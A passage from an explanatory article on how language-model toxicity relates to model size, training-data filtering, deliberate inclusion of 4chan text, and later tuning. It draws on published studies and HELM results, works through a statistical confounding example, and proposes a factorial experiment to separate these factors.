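| DeepMind, C4 | 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| DeepMind, C4 | 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| DeepMind, C4 | 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Longpre, C4 | No filter | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| Longpre, C4 | 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 |
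| Longpre, C4 | 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Longpre, the Pile | No filter | 100% | 88.9 | 44.4 |
| Longpre, the Pile | 0.7 | 91% | 83.3 | 39.9 |
| Longpre, the Pile | 0.3 | 60% | 78.5 | 31.4 |

DeepMind's figures are toxicity probabilities from 25 continuations. Longpre and colleagues may have calculated their scores differently, so only the changes within each study are comparable. Both studies found large changes. DeepMind's mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and lowered toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts by 16 percentage points. Across the NVIDIA family, a 4,200-fold increase in size changed the same metric by 3 points.

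Filtering also makes a model worse at predicting text, but that general loss of ability is too small to explain the fall in toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.41. After the strictest filter, DeepMind's model predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, and the Gopher models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters had almost the same toxicity probability after toxic prompts (0.90 and 0.91). Prediction error also rose more on the kind of text that the filter removed, by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic and by 7% on those least likely to be.

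A more serious objection is that both studies used Perspective to choose the documents and to score the results, so part of the improvement could come from removing text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. DeepMind's human ratings provide some reassurance. In the small test with tweets as prompts, the strictest filter lowered the average human toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English.

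*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) used a language model to find and remove training documents that made certain hateful or politically charged phrases more likely. Filtering with all the phrases combined reduced maximum toxicity from 0.93 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for a banned-word list alone.

Smaller data decisions matter too, and filtering for quality can increase toxicity. Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that keeps text resembling Wikipedia, books and other well-edited sources. When they used it to remove the lowest-quality 9% of C4, toxicity after non-toxic prompts rose from 41.8 to 46.0. One possible reason is that the documents Perspective rated as highly toxic had better text quality on average than the others, partly because books contain both careful prose and strong language. This can't be the full explanation, since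 removing the highest-quality text also raised toxicity. GPT-3, GLaM and LLaMA all used quality classifiers, so their developers may have unintentionally made them more toxic.

Leaving Wikipedia out of the Pile removed only 2% of the data but raised the non-toxic score from 45.4 to 49.4. Leaving out books lowered it to 43.5.

Shifts of a few points may be partly noise, because these figures appear to come from a single training run per dataset. On the Pile, removing documents scoring above 0.9 lowered the score after toxic prompts to 80.4, but a stricter threshold of 0.7 gave 83.3. A stricter filter should not make a model more toxic, so run-to-run variation of about three points seems likely. The strictest C4 filters had a far larger effect than that.

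### Keeping toxic text on purpose

More recent work questions whether filtering is the best policy for models that developers will tune afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the training data of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

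The next table gives toxicity scores on 3,000 RTP prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Later step | Trained on clean data | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
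| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The base model trained with 4chan text was about 48% more toxic than the clean version, but it was the less toxic of the two after every later step. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more abusive text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxic output easier to suppress. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity in text slightly more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan data.

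The steering result partly reflects a loss of quality, because strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. DPO caused almost no such loss, so its result is more impressive. The small difference after supervised fine-tuning could easily be noise, since there were only two seeds. Toxicity after DPO and fine-tuning stopped falling at around 10% to 15% 4chan text and was higher again at 20%.

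All of these models are the same size, but the experiment shows that tuning can reverse a ranking of base models trained on different data. Tuning could also reverse a ranking of base models of different sizes, so a rise in toxicity with size among base models is weak evidence about the products that developers build from them.

### How tuning obscures size

Tuning can change toxicity much more than size does. Among Wang and colleagues' untuned models, toxicity probability over all RTP prompts was between 57% and 59% at every size. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on non-toxic text that it had generated itself, the figure fell to 37%, but when they used comments that people had labelled as non-toxic, it rose to 61%.

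Tuning can also create a size trend that the base models lack. For example, Wang and colleagues' detoxification worked less well on their larger models, so a researcher who saw only the tuned versions could wrongly conclude that size makes base models more toxic.

HELM ranks OpenAI's base and tuned models together. OpenAI named its base GPT-3 models ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, and reused the names for tuned versions, which presumably follow the same order of size. The table gives toxic fractions after toxic prompts in HELM release v0.2.2, as Pozzobon and colleagues published them.

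| Name | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| babbage | 0.086 | 0.104 (text-babbage-001) |
| curie | 0.090 | 0.107 (text-curie-001) |
| davinci | 0.105 | 0.101 (text-davinci-002) |

The base models become more toxic from top to bottom, while the tuned ones stay roughly level. Someone who compared a small OpenAI model with a large one without accounting for tuning could therefore get different results depending on the pair. Toxicity increases by 0.015 from the base babbage to text-davinci-002, but barely changes from text-babbage-001 to the base davinci.

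None of these gaps is larger than HELM's sampling error, so the table doesn't show that tuning made the smaller models more toxic. Part of the apparent increase also came from the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts, the score for text-babbage-001 fell to 0.095 and the score for the base babbage fell to 0.083.

Instruction tuning did not clearly reduce toxicity here, possibly because HELM gave the models sentence openings with no instructions. Wang and colleagues cite a result for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which wrote 25% fewer toxic outputs than the 175-billion-parameter base model when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. How much tuning lowers toxicity therefore depends on the tuning method and the prompt, neither of which has much to do with the number of parameters.

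### Does a weak correlation mean no effect?

Jain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.015 between size and toxicity across model families. A simple reading is that size has almost no effect on toxicity, since larger models would otherwise be noticeably more toxic on average.

The first step assumes that nothing else about the models hides the effect. Suppose the toxicity of a model is

toxicity = a + b·log₁₀(size)

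where *a* is a baseline that depends on the family's data and tuning, and *b* is the increase for every tenfold increase in size. A researcher who ignores families and fits one line through all the models will find, on average,

pooled slope = b + cov(a, log₁₀ size) / var(log₁₀ size)

The second term is zero only if a family's baseline is unrelated to the size of its models. If the developers of larger models use cleaner data or more careful tuning, the term is negative and can cancel *b* completely.

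Here is an invented example with two families. In both, the toxic fraction rises by 1.5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Family trained on raw forum text | Family trained on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% | – |
| 1 billion | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| 10 billion | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| 100 billion | – | 8.5% |

Across all six models, the correlation between toxicity and the logarithm of size is exactly zero, and the largest model is slightly less toxic than the smallest. Size has the same effect in both families, but the effect does not appear in the pooled correlation because the family with the larger models starts from a lower baseline. Comparing models only within their own family recovers the increase of 1.5 points.

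A 5.5-point difference in baselines is plausible. In HELM, T5 and T0++ differed by about 10 points after toxic prompts, even though they are the same size. It is less clear whether larger models tend to have lower baselines. Large laboratories may filter abuse more carefully, but the quality filters that many of them use seem to raise toxicity.

A correlation can also be small because toxicity varies widely from text to text. In Pozzobon and colleagues' rescored data, the toxicity scores of the human endings in RTP have a standard deviation of 0.27. If the Pythia models' continuations vary about as much, size can account for only about 2% of the variation in that family's individual scores, a correlation of roughly 0.15, even though the average score rises by more than half from the smallest model to the largest. A correlation across individual texts is therefore a poor measure of how much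 size matters, and the average difference between small and large models is more informative.

Jain and colleagues' figure is still only a tenth of 0.15, so variation between texts does not fully explain why it is so low. Differences between families probably explain some of the rest. The plateau may also contribute, since many models in such a pool are large enough for toxicity to have stopped rising.

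A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a real effect of size, but evidence for that effect has to come from comparisons within families. In HELM's base families, toxicity changes little with size.

### When a trend belongs to the data

The opposite mistake is to treat a trend within one family as the effect of size in general. The equation above assumes that *b* is the same for every family, but *b* could depend on the training data. If toxic language belongs to the rarer part of the data, as Jain and colleagues suggested, the amount of abuse in a corpus should affect how large a model must be before it writes abusive text, and how steeply toxicity then rises with size.

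Suppose a developer trains two models, with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, on a very clean corpus, and both produce toxic text 1% of the time. The developer then trains models of the same sizes on a corpus with a lot of forum text, and they produce it 4% and 8% of the time. In this case, the effect of size depends on the corpus. A study of the family trained on forum text would correctly report that the larger model produces toxic text twice as often, but that finding would not hold for the other family.

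Differences in training data could explain some of the disagreement between laboratories, but they also used different metrics and sampling methods, so the published results can't show how much of it is due to data.

### An experiment that could separate the factors

Each existing study varies only some of the relevant factors. DeepMind compared model sizes using a single corpus, and Li and colleagues changed the corpus while keeping model size fixed. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) may come closest to combining the two. It compared filtering out toxic training text with labelling it so that users could later prompt the model for non-toxic text. The researchers trained four model configurations with variants of the labelling method. They also replaced the filtered toxic samples with non-toxic ones, which separates the effect of toxicity from the effect of having less data.

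A full experiment would train a model of every size on every corpus. For example, a laboratory could use five sizes (100 million, 400 million, 1.6 billion, 6.4 billion and 25.6 billion parameters) and three corpora. The first corpus would be ordinary web text. In the second, non-toxic documents would replace the toxic ones, and in the third, extra toxic documents would replace some of the non-toxic ones. All three would have the same number of tokens and as similar a mix of subjects as possible. Training each combination with three random seeds would produce 45 models.

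The results would then fit

toxicity = overall average + size effect + data effect + combined effect + seed noise

If toxicity rose by the same amount with size whichever of the three corpora the models were trained on, size would have an effect of its own. If it rose steeply with size for models trained on toxic text but stayed flat for those trained on clean text, the effect of size would depend on the training data, and a single figure for it would be misleading. Comparing runs with different seeds would show which differences are larger than the variation between two runs of the same training setup.

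The laboratory would also have to keep the test constant. Every model would continue the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and all the prompts would be newer than the training data to rule out memorisation. The researchers should report the toxic fraction separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and score all the texts on the same date with a fixed version of an open classifier. They could then tune all 45 models with one recipe and repeat the test to see whether the trend among base models persists.

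The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. If every model is trained on the same number of tokens, compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the largest size would use about 75% of the total. Training that size with one seed per corpus instead of three would halve the compute for the whole experiment, and the smaller models would still give an estimate of the noise between seeds. However, this noise might be different at 25.6 billion parameters, close to the sizes where the published results disagree most.
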